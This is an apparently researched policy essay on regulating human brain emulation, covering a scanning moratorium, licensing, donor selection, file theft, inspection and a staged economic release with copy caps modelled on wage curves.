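In each of these cases, scientists could name the forbidden act in a sentence and keep most of the surrounding research, so the cases don't suggest that a general moratorium on neuroscience would work. Where breaches came to light, journalists or the people responsible revealed them. Mirror life is the closest match to brain emulation, because the field is small and the dangerous product is years away. An equivalent agreement for emulation would be not to image a whole human brain at the level of synapses. Researchers would give up nothing for at least a decade, because nobody could do it anyway, and fewer than 500 people would need to agree at first.

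Breaches would be harder to detect than in cloning or embryo editing, because a finished scan is a file and there is no child whose DNA could prove the breach. The profit motive would also appear late and suddenly. A company gains little by cheating while a copy costs $40,000 an hour to run, but once the cost falls below a professional's wage, the profit forgone by complying could exceed that in any of the four cases. The agreement would not restrict modelling, so by then cell models might be ready for the first scan.

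## Licensing a few first projects

An agreement not to scan a whole human brain is easy to keep while almost nobody can do it. Once laboratories can, a government could make it a crime to create or run a human emulation without a licence, and issue very few licences. Nobody seems to have drafted such a licence, so its terms have to be worked out from the few papers that discuss whom to scan first and how the first emulations might behave, and from the way regulators have licensed other alarming technologies.

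### One project, several rivals or a joint one

A single licensed project would have the fewest files to guard and no domestic competitor to beat, but the regulator could hardly threaten to close it. If the project hid a failed test, closing it would end the country's whole programme and leave its emulations without the only staff who knew how to run them, and the managers would know this. They would also control whose mind became the template for later copies.

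Several licensed projects could check one another's results. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, suggest that having more than one team would prevent tunnel vision. But competing teams also race each other. The public Human Genome Project originally planned to finish in 2005, but in 1998 a new company, Celera, promised to sequence the genome in three years. The public scientists switched to producing a rough draft first, and both sides announced drafts in June 2000. The public draft covered about 90% of the genome, and filling most of the gaps took three more years. The incomplete draft harmed nobody, but an emulation of 90% of a brain would be a brain-damaged person.

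Fines would not easily remove the temptation to skip tests. Suppose two equally matched projects compete for a prize of $10 billion, and each has a 10% chance of a serious flaw that six months of final testing would catch. A project that skips the tests while its rival runs them raises its chance of winning from 50% to nearly 100%, which is worth about $5 billion. The fine for running a flawed emulation would have to be about $50 billion to cancel that gain, because the project would pay it only one time in ten. With five equally matched projects, the gain is about $8 billion and the fine would have to be about $80 billion. A regulator would do better to run the tests itself and give every project that passes the same starting date.

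More projects also mean more places to steal from. If each site had a 2% chance a year of having its files stolen, the chance of at least one theft over ten years would be 18% with one site and 64% with five. The 2% is invented for illustration, but any risk per site adds up in much the same way.

A joint international project would end the race among its members and put no single government in charge. It would also be slow. ITER, the fusion reactor that the European Union, the United States, China, Russia and others are building in France, was due to start up in 2016, and its managers now expect research operations to begin in 2034. Staff from every member country would have access to the emulation files, and some would probably report to intelligence services at home.

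| Arrangement | Concentration of power | Pressure to cut corners | Risk of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | High | Low at home, high if a foreign rival is close | Lowest |
| Several rivals | Lower | High unless they share a starting date | Rises with each site |
| One joint project | Shared, if members can block one another | Low among members | One site, but many insiders |

A joint project looks best if most of the countries able to build an emulation join it. Whichever arrangement a government chose, it would also need a second organisation licensed to look after emulations but not to make them. The regulator could then close a project without leaving its emulations without care. The drawback is that one more site would hold emulation files.

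### Who may hold a licence

Ten copies at $350 million a year each would cost $3.5 billion a year, more than twice CERN's annual budget. That would rule out most candidates except governments and very large companies, and both have reasons to misuse the copies. A company would want to sell their labour, and a government might want to use them as soldiers and police.

Legislators could bar the armed forces, the police and firms that hire out workers from holding a licence, and instead license a foundation that the government funds but does not direct. The foundation would need several years' funding in advance to stay independent, because a minister who could cut its budget every year would in effect direct the project.

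### Whom to scan

Feygin and colleagues compare choosing the first person to emulate with deciding what sort of god people would like to have. They think emulation will inevitably lead to superintelligence, which seems doubtful for the first copies given the hardware figures. The choice also matters because a large share of later copies may descend from the first few people scanned.

Feygin and colleagues reject a popular election and propose choosing donors in three stages. The project would first advertise worldwide and screen out applicants who fail basic requirements. The rest would take personality tests, made long to deter anyone who wasn't serious. A small group would then live with one another and the researchers for as long as the budget allowed, so that staff could see how candidates behaved outside the tests and candidates had time to change their minds. Candidates would be between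 21 and 65, the same upper limit as for American airline pilots. The researchers would exclude people with brain injuries, dementia, convictions for violence or any of several psychiatric diagnoses, including bipolar disorder. They would look for charitable people who care little for power. Because an emulation's memories would reveal private information about the donor's family and friends, the researchers would consider asking for their consent as well.

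This plan assumes that the donor survives the scan and receives lifelong support. But the scanning methods closest to working all start by cutting up a dead brain. A healthy volunteer of 40 would have to agree to die, which no ethics committee is likely to allow. Realistic donors are people dying of an illness that spares the brain, such as some cancers, and they could not be observed for years first. Most deaths in rich countries also come after 65. A regulator would probably have to raise the age limit, vet volunteers while they are well and keep them on a register, much as bone marrow registries do.

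Feygin and colleagues would also bar project staff and their relatives from being scanned. They take the rule from the Human Genome Project, which refused DNA from its laboratories' staff because they might feel pressured to donate. Celera didn't follow that rule, and in 2002 its founder, Craig Venter, revealed that much of the genome it had sequenced was his own. The founder of an emulation project would be far more tempted, since the first person scanned might go on living indefinitely. People with no tie to the project should therefore choose whom to scan. The rule is hard to reconcile with the paper's preference for uploading a team of AI safety researchers together so that they could restrain one another, because the field is small and many of its best people would already be advising the project.

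The proposal to choose a passive, conflict-averse donor is risky because such a person, though pleasant to work with, would also be the easiest to exploit once copied in large numbers. The first people scanned need to be kind, but also able to refuse an order.

### Copies with identical motives

Rulers have never been able to rely completely on their soldiers. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted KGB commandos to storm the Russian parliament building. The commandos refused, and the coup collapsed. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains how copying could remove that obstacle:

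1. A project saves an emulation's state. It then runs copies through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspects the software directly, until it knows where the person's loyalties lie.
2. Every copy started from that file begins with the same loyalties.
3. Experience would gradually change them, so each copy works for a short time before the operator deletes it and starts a fresh one from the same file.
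4. The operator can repeat this for any number of copies, and so staff an army, a civil service and a police force whose views never drift.

The third step needs people who accept deletion. Shulman thinks some people already would. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third leaned towards the view that a person survives being destroyed and rebuilt exactly somewhere else, and slightly fewer towards the view that the person dies. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of dying for their country.

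He also expects these self-sacrificing superorganisms to do well in business. An operator could save an emulated worker when she is most alert, start a copy from that save for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards, which might multiply output several times. Operators could teach thousands of copies by different methods and keep only those that learned best. In war, a state made up of such copies might accept losing 90% of them, because it could replace them from the same files.

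A force of this kind could have one officer for each resident outside it. Shulman says it could enforce a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent, depending on the values in the saved file. If rivalry between emulations comes first, their values may become quite inhuman before anybody can stop it. He therefore suggests shaping the first emulations "through careful selection, testing, and cultivation".

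In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that shared values are harder to maintain and achieve less than Shulman supposes. Families and small teams share values closely, but firms do so less and nations less still, even though coordination would help at every scale. A large mind's values may not be contained in a small file that an operator can copy unchanged throughout a big organisation. Copies adapt to their different jobs, and finding and removing the resulting differences could be expensive. Wiping the copies before they adapt would sacrifice specialised skill, because nobody can merge what a thousand specialists have learned into one mind, and the best all-rounder may be much worse at each job than the best specialist. Human evolution has also long favoured loyalty to a team, so Hanson suspects that pushing it further would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

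Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade would deliver most of the gains anyway. A copy could agree before it starts that it will receive certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay for itself. Emulations need property rights in any case, to stop strangers from robbing or enslaving them, and applying those rights among copies of one person adds little cost. He grants that workers copied from the same trained emulation will coordinate somewhat better than strangers. He expects organisations to grow a bit larger as a result, but not nearly enough for one to rule everybody.

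Hanson's reply is convincing about the economy, where specialists and new ideas matter, but less so about coercion. Guards and riot police can be interchangeable, and their employer may not mind if they learn nothing. Property rights also depend on enforcement, and Shulman worries about who would enforce them. Lawmakers can therefore accept most of Hanson's argument and still treat policing as a special case in a licensing law.

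The first licensed project could not create a police force of 100,000 copies, which would need two billion chips, about a hundred times the world's present stock. At the growth rates given earlier, the world would have enough chips in four to seven years if all of them were used for this. The first licence still needs to include the rules, because the files made under it will exist when there are enough chips to run that many copies.

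Four conditions would go most of the way:

- The licence holder may not use copies in policing, the armed forces, prisons or its own security.
- It may not delete a copy and start another from an earlier state to get a more willing worker. A copy that has begun to live either keeps running or goes into storage.
- The regulator's examiners run the psychological tests and keep the results. The tests that reveal a dangerous character would also identify an obedient one, so the project shouldn't have them.
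- Compressing an emulation to run on fewer chips requires separate permission.

Feygin and colleagues ask whether it is ethical to terminate an emulation that stops seeing the value of the project and refuses to work, and whether it is bound by a contract that only the original signed. They leave both questions open. The second condition above answers the first question, since a copy could not lawfully be ended for refusing to work. Holding the copy to that contract would defeat the purpose of choosing people who can refuse, so the safer rule is to ask for its own agreement soon after it starts.

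### What a thief could do with one file

Copying an emulation is much cheaper than scanning a brain, so a thief needs to succeed only once. *Replication Ethics* (2017) describes a thought experiment in which making many emulations of one person takes a single scan, and any work to speed up the software also has to happen only once. A thief who took one finished emulation would benefit from the scanning, modelling and tuning.

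The size of the files gives some protection against theft. The compressed images from a human scan would fill 16 to 22 exabytes and take more than 400 years to send over a line that carries 10 gigabits a second. The finished emulation, at one to three petabytes, would take between nine days and four weeks on the same line, which a guard watching outgoing traffic ought to notice. An insider could instead carry the emulation out on nine to 25 of the largest solid-state drives, which would fit in a rucksack. A compressed emulation that fitted on one chip would take about a minute to send, which is the reason for controlling compression separately.

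Early thieves would also need somewhere to run the file. At natural speed, the chips must exchange signals every tenth of a millisecond, and light travels only about 20 kilometres through glass fibre in that time. The 20,000 chips must therefore sit close together, or within perhaps 200 kilometres if engineers find a way to exchange signals less often. Thieves could not use hijacked home computers scattered around the world. For some years only states and a few large companies could run a stolen emulation, but other thieves could store it until computing became cheaper.

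If someone stole an emulation from a licensed project, nobody could undo the theft. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, an organisation that specialises in secrecy. The group published one of them in April 2017, and within a month somebody had built it into WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. A stolen emulation would spread in the same way, except that each file would hold a person, whom the thief could put to work or torture. The licence would then restrict only the people who obeyed it, and other firms would reasonably ask why they should wait while criminals sold the same person's labour.

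### Security, openness and the sealed project

For these reasons Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the danger of emulation depends on whether attackers or defenders usually win in computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, and expect it to destabilise relations between states if they can't. A group that could break into other people's machines would not need a licence, a data centre or a budget. Its copies might also include skilled hackers who could capture more machines. The need for 20,000 neighbouring chips prevents this at first, but compression would make it possible.

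Their tentative support for open research depends on the same question. Publishing the methods and code lets outsiders find faults, but if systems are deeply insecure, it also gives a thief everything needed to run an emulation except the scan, which would be easy to steal.

Cryptographers have a rule, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Under the same rule, a licensed project would publish its simulation software and test results and encrypt its scans. Unlike a key, though, a scan cannot be replaced after it leaks, because nobody can change a dead donor's brain. Keeping the software secret as well would hinder a thief who got only the scan, but not one who took a running emulation, which contains both.

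Some people would prefer to seal the whole project, with guards, vetted staff and no publication until the end, but the best-known sealed project leaked. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design. The four-year lead that Salamon cites therefore partly reflects the time needed to build a plutonium factory, and someone who stole an emulation would not have to build anything equivalent.

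Keeping a project secret also gets harder with time. If a project with 2,000 staff loses and replaces a tenth of them each year, then by the tenth year roughly as many people will know its methods outside the project as inside. Even if the methods never leak, every rival will know the effort is worthwhile once news gets out that emulation works. Meanwhile, outsiders cannot check whether the project mistreats its emulations or has started more of them than it admits. Secrecy is worthwhile for the files, but a government that tries to keep the methods secret will probably fail, and will have given up outside scrutiny in the attempt.

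### Inspection and closure

Inspecting a project a few times a year would be too infrequent, because it could start a hundred copies in an afternoon. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually keeps two inspectors permanently at each nuclear power station, and reassigns them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the operators. An emulation project could afford many more. Twenty resident inspectors at $200,000 each would cost $4 million a year, about 1% of the cost of running one copy.

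Inspectors would also need technical control over the files. The project could encrypt each emulation so that it starts only when both the project and the regulator supply a key. Inspectors would then authorise each new copy instead of looking for it afterwards. A running copy has to be decrypted in memory, where a skilled engineer might steal it, so encryption would work more reliably against a manager who wanted a few extra copies.

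Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), is funded mainly by fees from clinics and their treatments, which is possible because it regulates many clinics. An emulation regulator funded the same way, with a single licence holder, would depend on that holder for its whole income, so the legislature should fund it directly.

A licence could end when it expires, when the holder breaks a condition, or when the holder runs out of money. In each case the emulations would pass to the custodian organisation, and the regulator would destroy its key to the project's own files. A theft should suspend the licence until investigators know how it happened. The suspension should apply whether or not the holder broke a rule, because a holder who expects punishment for reporting a theft may hide it.

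### How Britain licensed mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy, carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Harmful variants in those genes cause incurable and sometimes fatal diseases in about one birth in 5,000. To perform mitochondrial donation, a team in Newcastle fertilises an egg from the patient and another from a healthy donor. The embryologists then replace the chromosomes in the donor's fertilised egg with those from the patient's. The child has its parents' chromosomes and mostly the donor's mitochondria.

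Critics said that Parliament had rushed the law. Craven, Herbert and colleagues (2015), in *Research into Policy*, reply by pointing to 17 years of reviews and debates. They belonged to or advised the team that hoped to offer the treatment, but the dates are a matter of record. The team applied to the HFEA for a research licence in 2004 and received it sixteen months later. In 2008, before the method was ready, Parliament passed a clause allowing it to approve the treatment later through regulations. A scientific panel reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014, and each time found no evidence that the technique was unsafe, which is weaker than finding that it was safe. An ethics council and a public consultation also supported the treatment. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 and the House of Lords by 280 to 48.

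After the vote, the HFEA advised clinics to wait for more expert advice, and it did not invite applications until December 2016. It would first assess a clinic's staff and equipment, and then each patient separately. It licensed the Newcastle clinic in March 2017, noting that this was only the first stage. Approval of the first two patients took nearly another year, according to BioNews' *Women selected for mitochondrial donation in UK*. Under the HFEA's *Regulating mitochondrial donation*, a clinic that wants to change its embryologists has to seek approval again. An emulation licence could borrow that rule and name everyone with access to the files.

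Progress after that was slower than the clinic had planned. Newcastle University (2017) announced that the team aimed to treat up to 25 women a year. By July 2025, the regulator had approved 35 patients, 25 of whom had begun treatment (HFEA, 2025). Under case-by-case approval and strict eligibility rules, that is fewer than five approvals a year, about a fifth of the rate the clinic had hoped for. Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease*, reported eight births and one continuing pregnancy. In the babies' blood, the mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA ranged from undetectable to 16% of the total. Some scientists now doubt that the benefits justify the risks (UA.News, *New data from the UK raise questions about MRT risks*), and the question will stay open until the children are older.

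Parliament's 2008 clause is the part most worth copying. Legislators could ban making and running human emulations now and include a power to license them by a later vote. That would save years when someone needs a licence, and no project could legally start before the vote.

### Copying, secrecy and profit compared

British regulators had time to consider each case because every attempt needed fresh donor eggs and a licensed embryologist working 8 to 13 hours after fertilisation. Hyslop and colleagues report 160 attempts to move the chromosomes, 127 of them successful, for those eight births, and a ninth would take as much work as the eighth. An emulation can be copied without a new scan, so approving each donor would control very little unless the regulator also approved each copy.

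The Newcastle team did not need secrecy either. It published its method in a medical journal, and a reader who wanted to use it would still need a laboratory, skilled staff and willing patients. The regulator publishes its decisions and protects only the patients' identities. An emulation regulator could be as open about its decisions, but the emulation files would need to be guarded as closely as state secrets.

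Profit played little part in the first treatments in Britain. The public health service agreed to pay for them if couples accepted long-term follow-up, BioEdge reported. In 2016, before any British clinic had a licence, an American doctor announced the world's first birth from mitochondrial donation, as Superinteressante's *Nasce primeiro bebê do Reino Unido com o DNA de três pessoas* reports. He had performed the procedure in Mexico. A review, *Current state of the art in the transmission of mitochondrial DNA*, lists only Britain and Australia as countries that regulate the Newcastle method by law.

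Clinics elsewhere have since found a bigger market for mitochondrial replacement than rare disease. Liu (2026), in *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议*, summarises a *Nature* investigation into clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas that offer the technique to women whose eggs have aged. One in Kyiv sells packages from $7,400. There is little evidence that it helps these women. A 2019 study of 30 participants led to one birth and a 2023 study of 25 led to six, but neither had a control group. Doctors worry that many children have been born this way without anyone monitoring their health.

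British licensing worked well for the purpose Parliament chose, but it applied only in Britain. Foreign clinics did limited damage to it because each can produce only one pregnancy at a time. But an unlicensed emulation project abroad could sell the same person's work to thousands of employers at once, including employers in the country that had refused it a licence.

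## Releasing emulations into the economy in stages

Besides licensing operators to run the first copies, a government has to decide how to get from ten copies to a million and what would make it stop on the way. The illustrative schedule below uses round numbers chosen to fit the running costs and rules already described.

### A sample schedule

| Stage | Cap | Permitted work | Measurements | Move up if | Move back if |
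|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 copies | Studying the emulations themselves, with no sale of their labour | Interviews with every copy, attempted thefts, surprise counts | Two years pass with no theft and every count matches the register | Someone steals a file or hides a copy |
| Trial | 50 copies | Listed uses, such as finishing a dead scientist's work | The same, plus how many copies take up an offer to stop working | Three years pass, and test complaints all reach the regulator | Copies report coercion and inspectors confirm it |
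| Growth | 100 copies, doubling every six months to 5,000 | Paid work in a few small trades | The same, plus pay in those trades against similar ones | Pay stays within 10% of similar trades for two years | Pay falls 20% behind, or inspectors find unregistered copies in 1% of sites |
| Open release | None, but every copy still needs registration and a bond | Any lawful job outside the army, police and prisons | All four: pay, complaints, thefts, unregistered copies | No further stage | Inspectors find unregistered copies in 1% of sites |

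When the schedule moves back a stage, nobody starts new copies and the list of permitted work shrinks, but no one is switched off. The growth stage has separate thresholds at 10% and 20% because, with only one, ordinary noise in wages would move the schedule back and forth.

A cap on the number of copies isn't enough, because a thousand copies running at five times natural speed do the work of 5,000 at natural speed. Shulman and Bostrom argue that a fast mind's gains from living longer should be measured in the time it experiences, and its labour should be measured the same way. But if the law capped every hour a copy lives, an hour of rest would use up an hour of work the owner could have sold, and owners would work their copies without a break. So the law needs one limit on the number of copies, since each can be stolen or abused, and another on the experienced hours they work, not counting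 rest.

The schedule should also limit how many copies come from one person. Hanson expected that the first few dozen people to be emulated might end up filling almost every kind of job, because they would have more experience than latecomers and a proven record. A slow release would extend that advantage by years. Reserving half of every increase in the cap for newly scanned people would reduce the advantage, though some of the workers employed would be less experienced.

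### What the measurements can show

Wages matter most for the original worry, but the effect of this many copies on them would normally be too small to detect. Suppose pay in a trade falls with the square root of the number of people doing it, so that four times as many workers halve it. Five thousand copies in a trade of a million people would then lower pay by a quarter of one percent. In a trade of 30,000, roughly the number of actuaries in the United States, they would lower it by 7%, which a statistician could detect. The regulator would therefore have to confine the growth stage to small trades, where workers would lose pay because of the experiment. Those workers should get some of the licence fees. The regulator would need the comparison with similar trades because AI will be changing pay everywhere at the same time.

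Complaints are much harder to interpret. If none of 50 copies complains, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 6% of such copies have a grievance. But the rule requires independent observations, and 50 copies of one woman are closer to a single observation.

The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing Hanson's book for Econlib (2016), gives a more troubling reason for doubt. He expects employers to copy "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who would serve without complaining, so a low count might only show that the employer chose well. In a second Econlib post (2016), he describes how an owner could start a few dozen copies, threaten them with death to see how much they can do, and then torture any other copy that falls short of that standard. The trial stage would also have a few dozen copies, so the regulator should ban using one copy's output as another's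 quota from the start.

A regulator would learn more by counting how many copies accept a standing offer to stop work at no loss to themselves than by counting complaints. Inspectors could also ask some copies to file a false complaint and check that it arrives.

The number of known thefts is a minimum, because a skilled thief copies the file and leaves the original in place. Decoy files that contain no emulation would help reveal thefts, since nobody would have a legitimate reason to open one. If 1% of data centres hid an unregistered copy, 300 of the surprise visits described earlier would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

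### How far cost alone would stage the release

For some years, the price of computing would limit copying more than any law would. All the AI chips in the world today could run about 1,000 copies, a fifth of the growth stage's cap of 5,000.

Hanson, in a later post on Overcoming Bias, dates the start of the emulation economy to when an emulation becomes as cheap as the median human worker. An average American worker costs an employer about $50 an hour, including benefits. Running costs would have to fall 400-fold, or 8.6 halvings, to reach that level from $20,000 an hour, the low end of the earlier estimate.

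That estimate could fall to as little as $4,000 for an hour's work, because the same chips might run a copy at up to five times natural speed. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, instead assumes that cost rises in proportion to speed, which fits later hardware better than the first machines. The estimate rises if copies rest, because a copy that works eight hours and rests for sixteen needs hardware all day. Hanson told io9 in *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that ending the copy after its shift would cut the hardware cost per working hour to a third. The licence conditions suggested earlier forbid that, so they triple the hardware cost of the work.

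| Case | Cost of an hour's work at the start | Halvings to reach $50 | Years if cost halves yearly | Every two years | Every three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural speed, no rest | $20,000 | 8.6 | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Five times natural speed, no rest | $4,000 | 6.3 | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| Five times natural speed, with rest | $12,000 | 7.9 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Natural speed, with rest | $60,000 | 10.2 | 10 | 20 | 31 |

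Starting from $40,000 instead would add one halving to every row. If compression succeeded, the table would no longer apply, and a legislature that had relied on the price of computing to limit copying would have no cap in force.

### What a capped copy earns

A cap starts to bind when the next copy would earn more than it costs to run. To see when that happens, and who gains from it, suppose that N copies can each earn this hourly wage:

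wage = $100 × (N / 1,000)^(−0.5)

Suppose the hourly wage is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, so that 1,000 copies earn $100 each and 4,000 earn $50. Suppose also that running a copy costs $5 an hour, and that copies work whenever they run. Without a cap, people go on making copies until the wage falls to $5, which happens at 1,000 × (100 / 5)² = 400,000 copies.

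With a cap, each copy earns more than it costs. Total profit per hour is N × (wage − 5), or 3,162√N − 5N. Each extra copy adds 1,581/√N dollars to revenue and $5 to costs. These amounts are equal when N is 100,000, so adding copies raises licence holders' total profit up to that number and lowers it beyond that.

The last column of the table shows how long cost alone would keep the number of copies at or below each level if the running cost started at $20,000 an hour and halved every two years.

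| Copies | Hourly wage | Wage above a $5 cost | Total profit per hour | Years until a cap at this level binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,000 | $995 | $9,950 | 9 |
| 50 | $447 | $442 | $22,000 | 11 |
| 1,000 | $100 | $95 | $95,000 | 15 |
| 5,000 | $45 | $40 | $199,000 | 18 |
| 100,000 | $10 | $5 | $500,000 | 22 |
| 400,000 | $5 | $0 | $0 | 24 |

The cap on the trial stage would therefore not limit commercial use for about a decade. The research cap might limit the number of research copies from the first day, because governments want them for reasons unrelated to wages.

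The profit on a single illegal copy is highest when the legal cap is low. At a cap of 1,000 it is $95 an hour, or $832,000 a year for an owner who keeps the copy working around the clock by restarting it from a rested state. If the authorities catch one such owner in twenty each year, the fine has to exceed $16.6 million per copy to make the crime unprofitable on average. At a cap of 100,000, a fine of about $900,000 would be enough. These figures assume that running costs have already fallen to $5 an hour while the cap is still low, as they might after a breakthrough in compression. If costs fell slowly and the cap was raised as they did, an illegal copy would never earn much.

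The table also shows why the growth stage can't end by suddenly removing the cap. Going from 5,000 copies to 400,000 overnight would cut pay in the affected work from $45 an hour to $5. Each doubling of the cap lowers pay by 29%. If legislators would accept a fall of at most 10% a year, the cap could rise by only 23% a year, and reaching open release would take about 21 years. If the cap doubled every year, it would take a little over six.

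### What the result owes to the assumed curve

The formula is invented, and some of the conclusions depend on it. If pay falls less steeply as copies multiply, the uncapped population is much larger and licence holders want to stop later. If pay falls steeply enough, they want to stop at once.

| Fall in pay when copies quadruple | Copies without a cap | Number at which total profit peaks |
|---|---|---|
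| 37% | 8 million | 2.4 million |
| 50% (the curve above) | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| 60% | 89,000 | 17,000 |
| 75% | 20,000 | The smallest number allowed |

The curve also treats copies as a separate kind of worker. If they do the same work as a million humans already in the trade, the first copies barely lower the wage. If the same square-root rule applies to humans and copies together, 100,000 copies would still earn about $95 an hour each. The temptation to cheat would then stay high through every stage of the schedule.

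Running costs would also rise above $5. Shulman expects copies to multiply until their demand for computers raises the price of computing to meet the falling wage. If that demand doubled the running cost to $10, copying would stop at 100,000.

The uncapped result also assumes that copies compete instead of colluding, as *The Age of Em* acknowledges in a passage that Econlib reprints. A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor asks whether copies that partly succeeded in holding wages up would earn 50% above subsistence or 1%, and thinks Hanson hints at 50%. On the curve above, 50% corresponds to about 178,000 copies and 1% to 392,000. Shulman adds that a superorganism could limit its own numbers to the most profitable level, so if a government lifted its cap, a superorganism might impose one of its own.

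### Caps that never rise

Once there were 100,000 copies, open release would cost the licence holders $500,000 an hour, or about $4.4 billion a year. Buyers of the work would gain $1 million an hour, but in small amounts spread over many firms that may not know about the vote. The human workers in the trade would side with the licence holders.

New York City's taxis show how long a limit on numbers can last. The city capped the number of cabs in 1937 and sold no new permits, known as medallions, for almost sixty years. By 2014 a medallion cost more than $1 million, so any increase in the number of cabs threatened medallion owners' life savings. The limit lost its force when companies such as Uber put tens of thousands of cars on the road that it didn't cover.

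A government could avoid creating assets like these by auctioning two-year permits and letting the cap rise automatically unless a measurement fails. But the auctions would bring in the most money at the same 100,000 copies, so the finance ministry would have as strong a reason as any licence holder to keep the cap there. The government could weaken that incentive by fixing in advance how much of the revenue it may spend and paying the rest into a fund it cannot touch until open release.

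### Unregistered copies and work moved abroad

Hanson thinks any rule that holds wages up will lead to slavery. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, on Overcoming Bias, he starts from Paul Krugman's observation about Russian serfdom that nobody gains by enslaving a worker whose free wage would barely cover his food. When Russia took the steppes from the nomads in the sixteenth century, land became plentiful and labour scarce, so the ruling class bound peasants to the land to avoid paying them more. In the same way, Hanson says, if a copy costs $10 a year to run and earns $100, many people will want hidden copies, perhaps made from ordinary emulations without their consent. He doubts that anyone could find them without constantly inspecting every object that might contain a computer. He would let wages fall until slavery is no longer profitable.

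His remedy removes the temptation, but it gives up what the cap was meant to protect. The warning is still sound, and taxing the licence holders doesn't solve the problem. A tax of $95 an hour would take away the legal profit, but someone with a hidden copy wouldn't pay it.

Copies also become easy to hide at about the time the cap begins to matter commercially. A cap of 1,000 starts to bind when the cost of running a copy falls to $100 an hour. At that cost, a copy needs the equivalent of only about 50 of today's chips, which fit in a rack or two in a back room.

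Inspectors would then have to rely on other signs, such as pay. If 1,000 registered copies ought to earn $100 an hour and the market pays $50, the curve implies that about 4,000 are working, 3,000 of them unregistered. That inference is only as good as the estimate of the curve. The law could also encourage hidden copies to report themselves by promising to register and protect any that do, even if the cap is full, at the creator's expense. An owner would respond by cutting the copy off from the outside world, which would at least limit the work it could sell.

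Wages can also fall because work has moved to copies abroad, without any crime at home. Hanson wrote in 1994 that if one country restricted copying, another would go ahead. A contract drafted by a copy overseas looks like any other email attachment. Suppose 5,000 registered copies work at home and 15,000 foreign ones sell into the same market. Pay falls from $45 to $22 an hour, and the schedule requires the regulator to return to an earlier stage. Cutting the number of domestic copies to 50 would raise pay by only about $3.40 an hour, while 4,950 copies would lose their jobs. The regulator therefore has to ask buyers where their work comes from before it acts on a fall in wages, and large buyers could be required to report this as they report imports.

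### Reversing a stage

If the regulator moves the schedule back from a limit of 5,000 copies to a limit of 50, the other 4,950 are still people with memories, friends and perhaps debts. Their owners are not allowed to delete them, and the copies are not allowed to work. The cost of each way of keeping them depends on when the regulator lowers the limit.

| What happens to the 4,950 | At $100 an hour | At $5 an hour |
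|---|---|---|
| They keep running at natural speed | $4.3 billion a year | $217 million a year |
| They run at a thousandth of natural speed | $4.3 million a year | $217,000 a year |
| They go into storage | $60–180 million a year at today's storage prices | Less, if storage also gets cheaper |

In his 2012 talk, Hanson proposed that copies nobody wants to employ any longer could retire by running slowly. The blog Cold Takes suggests the same for copies made for a single task. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives an example in which a year at normal speed costs $100. A copy with $10 in savings could then run at a thousandth of that speed for ten cents a year, and live forever on 1% interest. It would experience about one week every twenty years, and the reviewer expects some war to destroy the data centre within what the copy would experience as a few minutes. At the same speed and interest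 rate, a copy that costs $5 an hour at normal speed could retire on about $4,400.

The slow option saves money only if copies share hardware. The operator would rotate a thousand copies through one set of chips, running each for about 86 seconds a day and keeping its memory in storage the rest of the time. The slow copies in the table would therefore need storage as well, which at today's prices would cost more than the running time. Friends and partners who share a rotation could at least stay synchronized with one another, and Hanson's suggestion that copies be made and retired in teams would make this easier.

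Any of these would leave people uncertain about their status. Something similar happened under DACA, a US programme begun in 2012 that protected from deportation people who had been brought to the country as children. The government tried to end it in 2017. In 2021 a federal judge barred new approvals but let existing members keep renewing their two-year permits, so hundreds of thousands of people kept their jobs without knowing for how long.

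If copying has to be reversed, no new copies should start, but those already running should stay. The bond posted for each copy would have to cover several years of running at natural speed, which is a good reason to delay the growth stage until running costs have fallen. If money runs short, copies should choose between storage and slow running, and stored copies should return before anyone starts a new one. Otherwise, licence holders would fill the reopened places with fresher workers and leave the stored copies in storage.

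### What a cap takes from would-be copies and from buyers

Anyone who thinks an ordinary working life is worth living can object that a cap prevents hundreds of thousands of such lives. One reader of Overcoming Bias remarks that someone who tries to ban your job, or your life, isn't your friend. Hanson compares an emulation who would rather have many poorer copies than be one rich self to parents who give up leisure to have children. Few people would let the state forbid parents that choice. Shulman and Bostrom add that such minds would have a strong claim to scarce resources because they would cost much less to support than humans do.

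A cap on the number of copies postpones lives, and would prevent them only if it never rose. A copy that hasn't been started doesn't experience missing anything, and unlike a child who is never conceived, it can be started later from the same file. The objection that a cap denies copies existence is therefore strong only if the cap is permanent. It also depends on the lives being good, which the early stages are partly meant to test.

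The claim to income fails on the curve used above. At open release, all 400,000 copies earn just enough to pay for their computers. Under a cap of 100,000, copies would have $500,000 an hour left between them if they, rather than the licence holders, kept the difference between their wages and their computer costs. Hanson similarly argues that taxing copies to compensate humans takes, per head, from the poor to give to the relatively rich. The same is true of a cap whose profits go to a licence holder's shareholders. Letting copies keep part of their wage above cost would answer this objection, but it would also create a small, comfortable group of existing copies with a strong incentive to keep newcomers out.

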